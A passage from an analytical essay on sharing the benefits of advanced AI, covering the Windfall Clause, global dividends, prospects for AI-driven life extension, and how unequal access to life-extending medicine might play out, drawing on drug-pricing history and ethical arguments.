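*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any enormous future profits. Unlike national tax revenue, the money could go to people anywhere. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's yearly output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of it, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

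In their example, world output in 2060 is $268 trillion, and a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion owes $488 billion, about a tenth of that profit. The other rows below apply the same rates to different profits, and the last column divides the amount owed among 10 billion people.

| Company's profit as a share of world output | Amount owed per year | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $24 billion | $2.40 |
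| 1.9% (the $5 trillion example) | $488 billion | $49 |
| 10% | $4.8 trillion | $485 |
| 50% | $58 trillion | $5,845 |

The clause would therefore provide a liveable income for everyone only if one company took a huge share of the world economy. Because the rates apply to each company separately, competition would also reduce the payments. If 20 companies made $250 billion each, they would earn the same $5 trillion between them and owe nothing.

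Yelizarova argues in *The Missing Institution* that the original clause is insufficient because companies can hide, move or reinvest profits to stay below the threshold. Signing has also become more expensive. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at $649 million for a company with a 1% chance of the windfall, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. At a 30% chance, it would be about $19 billion. They argued that American directors could lawfully sign because courts judge a promise by its expected cost when the company makes it, but this argument weakens as that cost rises.

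Valenti writes in *The Intelligence Dividend* that the clause "has mostly sat on the shelf since". OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their money and promised anything beyond that to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the limit when it restructured in 2025. Anthropic's commitments are larger than any other company's, but the roughly $300 billion of shares it counts as dedicated to the public good would give everyone on Earth a single payment of about $37.

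#### A coordinated tax

A worldwide tax on capital would make it harder for owners to avoid it by investing elsewhere, but it would not by itself help people in countries with little capital, because each government would keep what it collected. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest using a formula to divide each multinational company's profits among countries. A formula based only on sales is hard to manipulate, but it may disadvantage poor countries, whose people can't buy much.

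About 140 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%. In January 2026 they exempted American multinationals from the tax's main cross-border rules, after pressure from the United States. Trammell and Patel doubt that countries will agree on a lasting capital tax, and they call redistribution between countries "even more utopian".

#### A global dividend

Yelizarova, a researcher at the Windfall Trust, proposes a fund that would pay everyone a regular income, starting with the poorest communities. The money could come from shares in AI companies, from taxes, or from companies that replace many of their workers, which would have to contribute to keep their access to advanced AI. *Global Justice Report* (Chancel, Dietrich and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a fund that would pay dividends to countries, as part of a plan for equal access to education and health care.

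In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 57% of respondents chose free public services for their community if AI automated many jobs, and only 10% chose cash. But 67% wanted a global fund to send cash straight to people. The researchers suspect that respondents want public services but do not trust their governments to provide them, which would be a reason to pay people directly. Nearly two thirds would help the poorest regions first, even if AI had not caused their poverty.

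Paying everyone on Earth $1 a day would cost about $3 trillion a year, 17 times all the aid that donor governments gave in 2025. No state or company has promised anything close to this. OpenAI wrote in an April 2026 policy paper that the solutions "must ultimately be global", according to The Decoder, but it proposed a wealth fund for Americans. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced $1 million in grants for 14 projects, one of which includes an international working group run by the Windfall Trust.

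#### Shares in other countries' companies

A government can buy foreign shares without waiting for a treaty, as Norway's oil fund already does on a huge scale. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* mentions an "AI Growth Bond" that would likewise acquire shares in AI.

Few poor countries have money to spare for shares. To pay each of its roughly 57 million people $100 a year from a 4% return, Kenya would need about $140 billion of shares, roughly what its economy produces in a year. If AI raised the return to 18%, the same shares would pay each person $450, so buying early could be very valuable. Keeping the shares would also depend on foreign governments. Western countries froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, and a country that relied on income from American shares would have to stay on good terms with the US government.

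The Marshall Islands come closest to receiving a universal income from foreign wealth. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* cites them and Alaska as evidence that a global dividend could work. Since late 2025, every citizen living there has been entitled to about $200 every three months. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States helped build, partly as compensation for testing nuclear weapons on the islands. The wider agreement between the two countries also gives the American military exclusive access to the islands, so the Marshallese had something to offer in return.

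## Whether advanced AI would extend human life

Gifts of $500,000 from billionaires to each person on Earth might come too late for most of today's adults unless medicine lengthens their lives. Some leaders of AI companies expect that it will. They expect AI to speed up biological research, the faster research to produce treatments for ageing, and those treatments to greatly lengthen life. But AI could speed up the search for drugs without anyone finding one that slows ageing, and a drug that did might add only a few years.

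### A century of biology in ten years

In October 2024, Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. Those five to ten years would begin once AI could do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing robots or people to carry them out. He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026.

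Amodei estimated that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing cells, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Amodei guessed that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. He was very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of earlier ones.

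He also expected life expectancy to double to 150. It had risen from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so he called another doubling "on trend" (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*). At Davos in January 2025, he said the doubling might take as little as five to ten years "if we really get this AI stuff right" (Lifeboat Foundation, *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, 2025).

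The twentieth century is a poor guide because much of its gain in life expectancy came from preventing the deaths of children. A child who survives measles may live another 70 years, but few children in rich countries now die, so a second doubling would have to come mainly from keeping old people alive. Among adults, the yearly risk of death doubles with about every eight years of age. Halving the risk at every age would therefore make everyone as safe as someone eight years younger, and add about eight years to life. Cancer causes about a fifth of American deaths, and by the same reasoning a cure for all cancers would add less than three years. To raise life expectancy from 75 to 150, medicine would have to halve the risk more than nine times, to below one five-hundredth of its present level. Curing diseases one at a time would do much less than slowing aging, which makes people vulnerable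 to all of them.

### What AI has sped up so far

New drugs normally go through three phases of human trials. Phase I checks safety in a few dozen people, Phase II looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and Phase III tests the benefit in up to 3,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives pass rates from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator: about 70% for Phase I, 33% for Phase II and 25% to 30% for Phase III. At those rates, about 6% of drugs would get through all three.

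The most advanced drug from generative AI is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs. The company used AI to choose the protein to block and to design a molecule that blocks it. This took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. A post by the drug's developers on Springer Nature Research Communities puts the industry average for such work at 2.5 to 4 years, so AI probably saved 1 to 2.5 years. Insilico had its molecule by early 2021 but did not announce the first Phase III patient until September 2026 (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

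Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported the Phase IIa trial in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. In the trial, 71 Chinese patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could force out of their lungs rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. This is encouraging for a disease that normally only gets worse, but each group had only about 18 people. The new trial is a much better test because it will compare rentosertib with a placebo for 52 weeks in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026).

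Other drugs that companies found or designed with the help of AI have had mixed results.

| Drug | Condition | Latest trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Phase III | Beat an approved drug in June 2026 |
| Rentosertib | Lung scarring | Phase III | None yet |
| Recursion's REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Phase II | Safe, but with little evidence of benefit |
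| Verge's VRG50635 | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Early stage | Failed |

Zasocitinib is closest to approval, with an FDA decision due in early 2027, but it is a doubtful example of AI discovery. IntuitionLabs traces it to physics-based modelling that began around 2016 and was aimed at a target other scientists had already validated. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

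Andreas Bender and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), call the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited". Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, say that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into the field this decade. AI-designed drugs seem to pass Phase I more often than others, but Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that this advantage might not last into later trials. Even if every drug passed Phase I, the overall success rate would rise only from about 6% to about 9%, whereas doubling the Phase II pass rate would raise it to about 13%.

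This evidence does not refute Amodei, because he was describing AI that runs the whole research process, and companies have so far mostly used AI for particular steps. It does show that finding molecules takes up a small part of the total time. If discovery takes three years out of ten, the process would still take seven years even if AI made discovery instantaneous.

### Data that nobody has collected

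The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks even superintelligent AI would lack the data to cure ageing. Language models became good at language because companies trained them on billions of examples of it. Biologists have no comparable collection of molecular data on human bodies of different ages, sexes and genetic backgrounds. Miller argues that reading every scientific paper would not make up for this, just as reading papers about music would not teach a model to compose. Developers also improved language models with quick feedback from people, but it may take decades to learn whether a treatment was good for the body.

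Some of Miller's critics reply that AI could collect its own data by running trillions of tiny experiments on cells, or could simulate a body from its atoms up. Miller doubts that any feasible computer could simulate processes that last anywhere from tiny fractions of a second to decades. Amodei agrees that good biological data are scarce, but he expects AI to invent new ways of measuring and to improve simulations over time.

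The quality of the data may be a bigger obstacle than the quantity. *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz and Bender, 2026) points out that databases list more than a million molecules known to act on some biological target, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. A molecule that binds to its target in a dish may never reach the right tissue, may be toxic, or may have no effect on the disease. Daphne Koller, who founded the drug company insitro, compares today's AI to a locksmith who makes excellent keys for the wrong locks. Scientists have also measured hundreds of millions of single cells, but under relatively few conditions.

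The best-known success of AI in biology, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins. It learned from decades of laboratory results, and proteins fold in much the same way across species, so data from bacteria could help with predictions about people. For ageing, there is less data to learn from, and findings carry over less well between species. Coey (2026) still finds some hope in AlphaFold, because it shows that AI can solve messy problems with no simple underlying law. Koller, too, expects AI to transform health eventually, and thinks researchers can make medicines without a complete model of human biology.

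Miller's objection is most convincing against AI that only reads what people have published. AI that controls laboratories could fill many of the gaps, at least for cells and short-lived animals. But to learn what a drug does to a person over 30 years, researchers need either people who have taken it for that long or an earlier sign that reliably predicts the effect.

### How long a trial would have to be

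Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, so researchers need large trials to separate its benefit from chance. Approval can be quick when a treatment works very well, as with the Covid vaccines, which took nine months.

A rough calculation supports Amodei on the size of trials. Suppose researchers recruit 70-year-olds, about 2% of whom die within a year, and follow them for five years. They would need about 25,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that lowers the death rate by a tenth. They would need only about 750 if the drug halved the death rate. A treatment powerful enough to matter for his prediction would therefore be fairly easy to recognise.

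The vaccines are a less useful guide to how long trials of life-extending drugs would take. In a pandemic, unvaccinated people fall ill within weeks, so a difference appears quickly. In a trial of 40-year-olds, who rarely die, an effect on lifespan could take decades to appear. Shaywitz notes that no amount of computing power can make a slow disease progress faster. A five-year trial could also miss harm that appears after 20 years, which matters more for healthy people who would take a drug for life than for patients with a fatal disease. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) explains that the slowness is partly deliberate, because regulators want to be sure that drugs are safe and effective.

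More drug candidates could also lengthen the queue for evaluation. According to The Rundown AI's *Insilico’s AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients*, Amodei himself warned in June 2026 that the systems for evaluating medicines may struggle to keep up with the number of drugs AI produces.

#### Clocks that might shorten the wait

Researchers could finish drug trials much sooner if they could measure ageing itself instead of waiting for people to die. Ageing clocks are formulas that estimate a person's biological age from blood proteins, chemical marks on DNA or other measurements. If a drug reliably lowered this estimate, and the estimate reliably predicted how long people would live, a trial might take months.

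Insilico tried this with rentosertib. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* reports that the company measured 2,841 proteins in the blood of 42 of the 71 patients, at the start and after two, four and twelve weeks. Six clocks, which different groups had built by different methods, all indicated a shift towards a younger age. Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, finds the agreement interesting because ageing clocks often give conflicting results. But an improvement in patients' lungs may be enough to make their blood look younger, and a trial in people with lung disease can't easily distinguish this from slower ageing.

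Other drugs have also affected the clocks. *Toward actionable interventions in human aging (12th ARDD meeting, 2025)* reports results from human trials in which statins slowed one clock and semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, reversed another in people with HIV. Ryan Smith of the testing company TruDiagnostic, who presented these results, also warned of a "reproducibility crisis" caused by technical inconsistencies. In *Associations of proteomic age clocks with lifestyle risk factors*, a study of two European groups, adding a protein clock only slightly improved predictions of who would die.

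Even a clock that predicted death very well might mislead in a trial. Grey hair predicts death because old people have more of it, but dyeing it does not lengthen life. To find out whether turning back a clock does, researchers must treat people, read their clocks and then wait to see how long they live. Shaywitz, who worked on such indicators at the drug company Merck, says companies need a lot of evidence before they rely on one internally, and regulators need far more before they accept one in place of a clinical result. Once a long trial had provided that evidence, later trials could be shorter.

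### Drugs against ageing

Animals provide the best evidence that ageing can change. Coey cites an American government testing programme in which rapamycin, a drug used to prevent the rejection of transplanted organs, lengthened the lives of mice by about 10%. The same percentage would give a person who would otherwise live to 80 another eight years, but drugs that work in mice often don't work as well in people. Naked mole-rats show that a mammal can age extremely slowly, since their risk of death hardly rises with age. But they evolved this trait over millions of years, and nobody knows whether a drug could give it to an adult of another species. *Convergent Geroscience* describes a study in male monkeys, which are closer to humans, where long-term treatment with the diabetes drug metformin reduced molecular changes of ageing.

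Results in people are modest so far. In PEARL, a rapamycin trial reported in 2025, 114 healthy older adults took either one of two weekly doses of the drug or a placebo for 48 weeks. The drug did not significantly change the main outcome, fat around the internal organs, although women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain. The trial was much too short and too small to measure an effect on lifespan.

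A more ambitious approach tries to make old cells young again. ER-100 is a gene therapy that temporarily switches on three genes in the eye. It aims to make cells behave as they did when young without changing their type. It restored vision in mice and then in nonhuman primates, according to *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean* (Griffin, 2026). The FDA cleared the first human trial in January 2026, and Life Biosciences treated the first patient in June. The trial mainly tests safety, and success in one eye would still be a long way from rejuvenating a whole body.

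ER-100 and rentosertib both target particular diseases, partly because the FDA approves drugs for specific conditions and has never approved one for human ageing. A company that wants to sell an ageing drug therefore has good reason to test it on a disease first. TAME, a proposed metformin trial, is designed to get around this by measuring how long about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 stay free of several age-related diseases. Its organisers struggled for years to find funding, since metformin is a cheap generic drug that would earn no company much money.

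Drug approval rules leave some room for change. In February 2025 the FDA's veterinary centre agreed that LOY-002, a daily pill, could reasonably be expected to extend the lives of older dogs, a step towards conditional approval. Because dogs live short lives, a company can check within a few years whether the pill extends them.

### Where the figure of 1,400 years comes from

The largest figure in this debate is an average of about 1,400 more years of life, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that AI-driven medicine could give everyone the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, and keep it there. If the yearly risk never changes, the average remaining life is one divided by that risk, and 1/0.0007 is about 1,400 years.

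The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the assumption that medicine has defeated ageing and is not evidence that it will. Bostrom uses the figure to weigh the danger of AI against the years of life it might add, so he needs to know how much people would gain if the medicine worked. He also considers a case in which ageing remains and people gain only 20 years.

How much a person gained would depend on whether a treatment reversed ageing or only stopped it. The table uses Bostrom's figure and two of Coey's for someone who is 70 now.

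| What medicine achieves | Yearly risk of death | Years left on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | About 2%, and rising | 15 |
| Stops ageing at 70 | Stays at about 2% | About 50 |
| Restores the health of a 20-year-old | Stays at 0.07% | About 1,400 |

If people lived 1,400 years on average, half would die within about 990 years, because a few extremely long lives would pull up the average. Accidents, violence and suicide cause most deaths at age 20, so the average would depend heavily on dangers that medicine does little to prevent. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could reduce these dangers too, which would make his figure too low. But an additional one-in-a-thousand yearly risk of dying in a war would lower the average to less than 600 years.

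For people who are already old, the date of the first effective treatment matters more than any of these averages. Bostrom doubts that medical breakthroughs shortly before superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then take time to spread worldwide. If drugs continue to take about ten years to develop, an average 70-year-old will live to use only those that researchers start work on within the next five years.

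## Who would receive life-extending medicine

Suppose AI did lead to medicine that gave people another 1,400 years on average. How much danger would that be worth? Bostrom compares two choices. If nobody ever builds superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. If somebody builds it now, there is a probability x that everyone dies at once, and otherwise everyone gets the 1,400 years. Building it raises life expectancy if

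(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. In reply to a reader, Bostrom said that it could be highly misleading to call such a risk "acceptable", because this simple formula ignores important factors, including who gets the benefits.

Bostrom's paper takes into account that old and sick people have more reason to hurry than young and healthy ones. But it sets aside broader questions of distribution, such as whether citizens of the country that leads in AI would benefit more than others.

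### When only some people get the treatment

Another reader objected that the treatment might go only to the world's 3,000 or so billionaires. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours. The same calculation works for any fraction f of people who get the treatment, if everyone else keeps their 40 years. Building superintelligence then raises the average if

x < 1 − 40/(1,400f + 40(1 − f)).

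| Who gets the treatment | Average years left if nothing goes wrong | Risk below which the average rises |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,400 | 97% |
| One person in ten | 176 | 77% |
| One person in a hundred | 54 | 25% |
| 3,000 billionaires | 40.0005 | 0.001% |

These averages combine people with opposite interests. Someone sure to get the treatment gains life expectancy at any risk below 97%, however few others get it. Someone sure to be excluded loses life expectancy at any risk above zero, because everyone shares the danger. People who don't know whether they will get the treatment can use the same formula, with f as their own chance of getting it.

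This weakens Bostrom's argument that poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner than rich people do, since they have less to lose and more to gain. Suppose a poor person has 30 years left and a rich person has 40. If both are certain to receive the treatment, the poor person gains from superintelligence at any risk below 98%, and the rich person at any risk below 97%. If the poor person has only a one-in-twenty chance of receiving it, their limit falls to about 70%.

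People without access could still benefit in other ways. Under Bostrom's more general formula, which also counts quality of life, someone whose life became twice as good without becoming longer would gain at any risk below 50%. For people without access, the case for taking the risk would depend on whether they received a share of the money.

Late treatment is much better than none. Suppose one person in forty dies each year, as in Bostrom's model, and most people get the treatment 20 years after the rich. About 39% of this larger group would die before receiving it. But the group's average life expectancy would still be about 865 years, and the limit on acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to 95%. In reality, the risk of death rises with age, so the delay would be far worse for a 75-year-old than for a child.

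### Why rich people would spend more on staying alive

The economists Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, explain why people spend a larger part of their income on health as they grow richer. A third car adds little to the pleasure of a given year, but an extra year of life lets someone enjoy everything they own for longer. In their simplest model, the best way to divide income follows the rule

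health spending / other consumption = (elasticity of lifespan) / (elasticity of utility).

The elasticity of lifespan is the percentage by which life gets longer when health spending rises by 1%. The elasticity of utility is the percentage by which a year of life gets better when other consumption rises by 1%.

Suppose the value of a year of life is b − 1/c, where c is consumption and b is a constant. The elasticity of utility is then 1/(bc − 1). If bc is 5, the elasticity is 0.25. With a lifespan elasticity of 0.05, people should spend 20 cents on health (0.05/0.25) for every dollar of other consumption, or about 17% of their income. If consumption is ten times higher, bc is 50 and the elasticity of utility falls to about 0.02. People should then spend about $2.45 on health for every dollar of other consumption, or 71% of their income.

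Hall and Jones imagine a planner who divides the whole country's resources and values everyone's life equally. If people with the same preferences buy their own care instead, unequal incomes lead to unequal lifespans. Someone needs about 29 times the income to afford ten times the consumption and the extra health spending. The table compares two people whose incomes differ by that much.

| Lifespan elasticity | Poorer person's health share | Richer person's health share | Richer person's remaining life compared with the poorer person's |
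|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17% | 71% | 1.3 times as long |
| 0.40 | 47% | 88% | 4.9 times as long |

Both elasticities are within the range that Hall and Jones estimate from American data for 1950 to 2000. Their estimate is only 0.042 for the oldest people and between 0.25 and 0.40 for the very young and the middle-aged. Medicine that made spending as effective for old people as it has been for the middle-aged would therefore greatly increase the advantage of being rich.

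The result depends on treatment staying expensive, so that each additional dollar keeps buying more life. If a cheap pill did everything medicine could do, rich people would have nothing more to buy and the gap would close. Health spending has also grown more slowly than Hall and Jones projected. By their measure, health accounted for 5.2% of American spending in 1950 and 15.4% in 2000, and they expected the optimal share to exceed 30% by the middle of this century. By the usual measure, health spending is still only about 18% of GDP.

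#### The gap that already exists

Rich Americans already live much longer than poor ones. Congdon's *The Ethics of Extending Life* cites a 2016 paper that found that the top 1% of earners outlived the bottom 1% by 14.6 years among men and about 10 years among women. Better medical care explains only part of this gap. Poor people smoke more, for example, and bad health lowers people's earnings. Life-extending medicine could therefore widen the gap even if nothing else about poor people's lives got worse.

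Congdon also describes longevity clinics whose patients pay for tests and personal advice themselves. Jordan Weiss, who studies ageing at New York University, told her that making every such treatment free would not be enough, because patients would still need somebody to interpret the results. AI could probably provide that advice cheaply. But few of these clinics' methods have good evidence behind them, so people who can't afford them may not be missing many years of life.

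### Why the treatment might spread anyway

Optimists expect life-extending treatments to reach most people because many drugs are cheap to copy. A company may spend billions of dollars finding and testing a molecule, but once the patent expires, other companies can often make it for a few cents a dose. If rapamycin or metformin turned out to slow human ageing, almost any country could afford it.

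Other kinds of medicine are much harder to copy. Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease, had an American list price of $2.2 million when regulators approved it in 2023. One reason is that the company has to edit each patient's own cells. The patient then needs weeks in hospital. Robots could lower these costs considerably, but a treatment for ageing that worked this way would probably stay expensive for longer than a pill.

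Optimists also argue that public insurers would save money. Medicare, the American public insurer for people over 65, pays for much of the cost of treating heart disease, cancer and other illnesses that become common with age. If a drug kept people as healthy as young adults, the government could buy it for everyone and still spend less on hospitals. It would also want many people to take the drug, since rare side effects show up only among large numbers of users.

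#### The cost of pensions

A government that pays for health care usually pays pensions too. Suppose, with invented but realistic numbers, that a treatment saves $15,000 a year in medical costs for 15 years and adds 20 healthy years of life. The government saves $225,000 on health care. If the person draws a pension of $24,000 a year for the 20 added years, the government pays $480,000 more in pensions, which leaves it $255,000 worse off before it has paid for the treatment.

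Today, a government could solve this problem by raising the retirement age, because healthy 80-year-olds could work and pay taxes, but that would not help under full automation. If people lived twice as long and the number of births stayed the same, the population would eventually double. In the ten-person economy, a payment that kept pace with output would then take 32% of capital income instead of 16%. A rich society could afford this, but a government that cared only about its budget would save money whenever a recipient died. Governments would therefore have to extend life because voters wanted it or out of concern for people, as with the universal income itself.

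### How earlier drugs spread

#### HIV

From 1996, combinations of drugs turned HIV infection from a fatal disease into a manageable one, at first mainly in rich countries. In early 2001, a year of one such combination cost about $10,400 in the United States. Cipla, an Indian company that made copies of the drugs, offered it to the charity Doctors Without Borders for $350, according to the charity's *AIDS Triple Therapy for Less than $1 a Day*. The price for governments was $600. The Advocate (2001) reported that virtually none of the estimated 25.3 million people with HIV in Africa could afford such drugs at the time.

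The companies that owned the patents had already offered African countries discounts of 60% to 90%, but Senegal was still paying between $1,008 and $1,821 per patient. Debrework Zewdie told PBS that most of the countries hit hardest could never afford treatment, even at $1,000 a year. Copies then brought the price down much further. UNAIDS's *Big drops in the cost of antiretroviral medicines* (2021) puts the typical price in low- and middle-income countries at about $1,200 in 2003, and the price of most of the usual combinations in sub-Saharan Africa at under $100 by 2018.

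UNAIDS credits this fall in price to competition and activists. Treatment also required clinics and funding, and experts told VOA that lower prices were "only half the battle". PEPFAR, an American programme that began in 2003, and other donors eventually provided much of both. By the end of 2024, about three quarters of the world's people with HIV were receiving treatment. But AIDS had killed about two million people a year in the mid-2000s, and millions of those who died over the years might have lived if the price had fallen sooner.

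Doctors Without Borders later reported that the most affordable combination of older HIV drugs cost $87 a year, while newer ones remained expensive. The wait for cheap copies has recently become shorter for some countries. American regulators approved lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months, in June 2025 at a list price of about $28,000 a year. Within months, manufacturers had agreed to sell copies for $40 a year in 120 poorer countries from 2027. The agreements did not cover Brazil and several other middle-income countries.

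#### Hepatitis C

Sofosbuvir, approved in the United States in December 2013, cures most people with hepatitis C when they take it with other drugs. A 12-week course cost $84,000 in the United States. Egypt, which had one of the highest infection rates in the world, negotiated a price of $900 in 2014, and local companies later sold copies for less than $100. Egypt tested about 50 million people in seven months, starting in October 2018, and has treated more than four million.

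At first, public insurance in many American states covered the cure for hepatitis C only for patients whose livers already had serious damage. If insurers save by keeping people healthy, they should have wanted to treat patients earlier, because a cure prevents liver failure and cancer, which are expensive to treat. But the drug's cost came at once, while most of the savings would have come decades later. A private insurer had even less reason to pay, since most of its patients would have a different insurer by then. By 2022, only about a third of Americans diagnosed with the infection had been cured, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

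A treatment for ageing would have the same problem on a larger scale. Treating a 40-year-old might prevent a heart attack that would otherwise happen at 70, and the budget would have to cover everybody rather than the small minority with one infection.

#### Weight-loss drugs

Semaglutide is an example of a drug that many people could take for years to avoid illness. In a large trial among overweight people with heart disease, it reduced heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease by a fifth. In 2021, Novo Nordisk began selling it in the United States for weight loss as Wegovy, at a list price of $1,349 a month. Researchers estimated in 2024 that a company could make a month's supply for less than $5.

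Medicare could not pay for the drug as a treatment for obesity, because a 2003 law excluded weight-loss drugs. In November 2025 the Trump administration announced agreements for Medicare to pay $245 a month from mid-2026, for patients with certain medical conditions. In March 2026 the main patents expired in India and China, so local companies could sell much cheaper copies. Blake (2025), in *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, notes that wealthier Americans with diabetes have better access to drugs of this kind than poor ones.

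In all three cases, the price fell much further than most people would have expected from the first American price. The drugs had been fairly cheap to make from the beginning, so the discounts came from competition and bargaining. So if the first effective treatment for ageing is a pill, most people will probably get it late rather than never. A patent normally lasts 20 years from the application date, which makes the 20-year delay in the earlier calculation a reasonable guess for a country that waits for copies. The HIV case is less encouraging for the poorest countries, where treatment depended on foreign donors as well as low prices.

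### One national insurer or a market

A national insurer that covers everyone can bargain harder than one with a small share of the market, because a drug company it turns down loses most of its sales in the country. The insurer also keeps its patients for life, so it benefits if treating them now saves money later. Australia used its bargaining power to buy new hepatitis C drugs. In 2016 it began to offer them to all infected adults, under an agreement to pay roughly A$1 billion over five years however many people took them. Each additional patient then cost the government almost nothing in drugs, which gave it a strong incentive to treat as many as possible.

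A national insurer has a limited budget and may ration a drug that anyone with enough money could buy on the open market. About 3.4 million people in England met the medical criteria for the weight-loss drug tirzepatide when the National Health Service (NHS) began offering it for obesity in 2025. The NHS planned to treat 220,000 of them in the first three years. Most British users of weight-loss drugs pay for them privately.

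Life extension could make this problem much worse, because the usual test of value would approve treatments that no government could immediately buy for everyone. Suppose a treatment costs £500,000 and gives 100 healthy years. Even if the NHS discounts the value of later years at its standard rate of 3.5% a year, the treatment costs about £18,000 per healthy year, below the £20,000 to £30,000 that the NHS has long used as a guide. Treating all of Britain's nearly 70 million people would cost more than ten times what the country produces in a year. Treating people only as they turned 65 would cost around £375 billion a year, still well above all current public spending on health, and someone would have to decide whether to treat people who were already 80.

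When a national insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, the state must decide whether patients may buy it themselves. *Should Patients Be Allowed to Pay Out of Pocket?* discusses this for expensive cancer drugs in the Netherlands, where allowing it could undermine the principle that everyone gets care according to medical need. *Can Voluntary Health Insurance for Non-reimbursed Expensive New Treatments Be Just?* considers private insurance for such drugs, and weighs equality against people's freedom to spend their own money. A ban on buying life extension privately would be hard to enforce, since anyone rich enough could travel abroad for it.

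A national insurer also cannot equalise lifespans by itself. Men in the poorest tenth of areas in England live almost ten years less than men in the richest tenth, even though the NHS is free to both. The American figure compares individuals at more extreme incomes, so comparing the two gaps does not show how much difference the health system makes. But they suggest that equal access to a treatment would leave much of the existing inequality in place unless the treatment outweighed the effects of poverty.

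### The ethics of unequal lifespans

The philosopher John Davis divides people into those who can afford life extension, those who cannot, and those who could have it but refuse. He thinks the burdens on people who cannot afford it are probably too small to justify a ban that would deny others decades or centuries of life. In *Collective suttee* (2004), he compares such a ban with the burning of widows on their husbands' funeral pyres, because it would make some people die so that they did not outlive others.

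Davis's argument relies partly on the objection to levelling down, that it is wrong to make some people worse off if nobody becomes better off. In the World Economic Forum's *The ethical implications of living longer* (2018), he points out that there are too few organs for everyone who needs a transplant, but nobody wants to ban transplants. He also worries that a ban would delay the treatment becoming cheap enough for everyone. But he believes justice requires a society to subsidise access as far as it can afford to.

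People can accept this objection and still care about equality. *The ideal of equal health revisited* holds that equality is often good, even though levelling down never is. On this view, a government that can afford to treat only some people should still treat them, but it should choose them fairly and look for ways to treat the rest.

The ethicist Chris Wareham doubts that waiting for prices to fall is good enough. In Utrecht University's *Will billionaires be immortal?*, he says that treatments often take a long time to reach poorer people, if they arrive at all, and that many die in the meantime. The history of HIV drugs supports him, but it favors faster copying and more public money rather than a ban. If rich countries had banned the drugs in 1996, Africans would have had no drug to copy.

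#### Does one person's longer life harm another?

The levelling-down objection to a ban works only if the ban would help nobody. Davis considers one way other people's access might harm those without it. Dying at 80 may be a greater loss if you might otherwise have lived to 190. He suggests multiplying the extra years by the chance of getting them, so someone with a 20% chance of another 100 years loses 20 more years by dying.

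If a treatment gave 1,400 years, even a one-in-ten chance of getting it would add about 140 years to the loss. But by this measure, someone with no chance of getting the treatment would lose nothing extra, so the people whom society excluded most completely would count as the least harmed. How society treats them compared with others explains why their exclusion is unfair better than the number of years they lose.

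Blake worries that unequal lifespans could harm democracy. Citizens need to take each other's interests seriously, and he thinks it helps that rich and poor people go through similar stages of life. If the rich lived to 160 and the poor to 80, turning 50 would mean something different to each group, and the rich might come to see the poor as a different kind of creature. He does not think this settles whether to develop the treatments. The effect is hard to predict, and friendships between people of very different ages suggest it might be modest. But it would harm people without access, so the objection to levelling down does not apply to this concern.

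#### Owners and rulers who do not die

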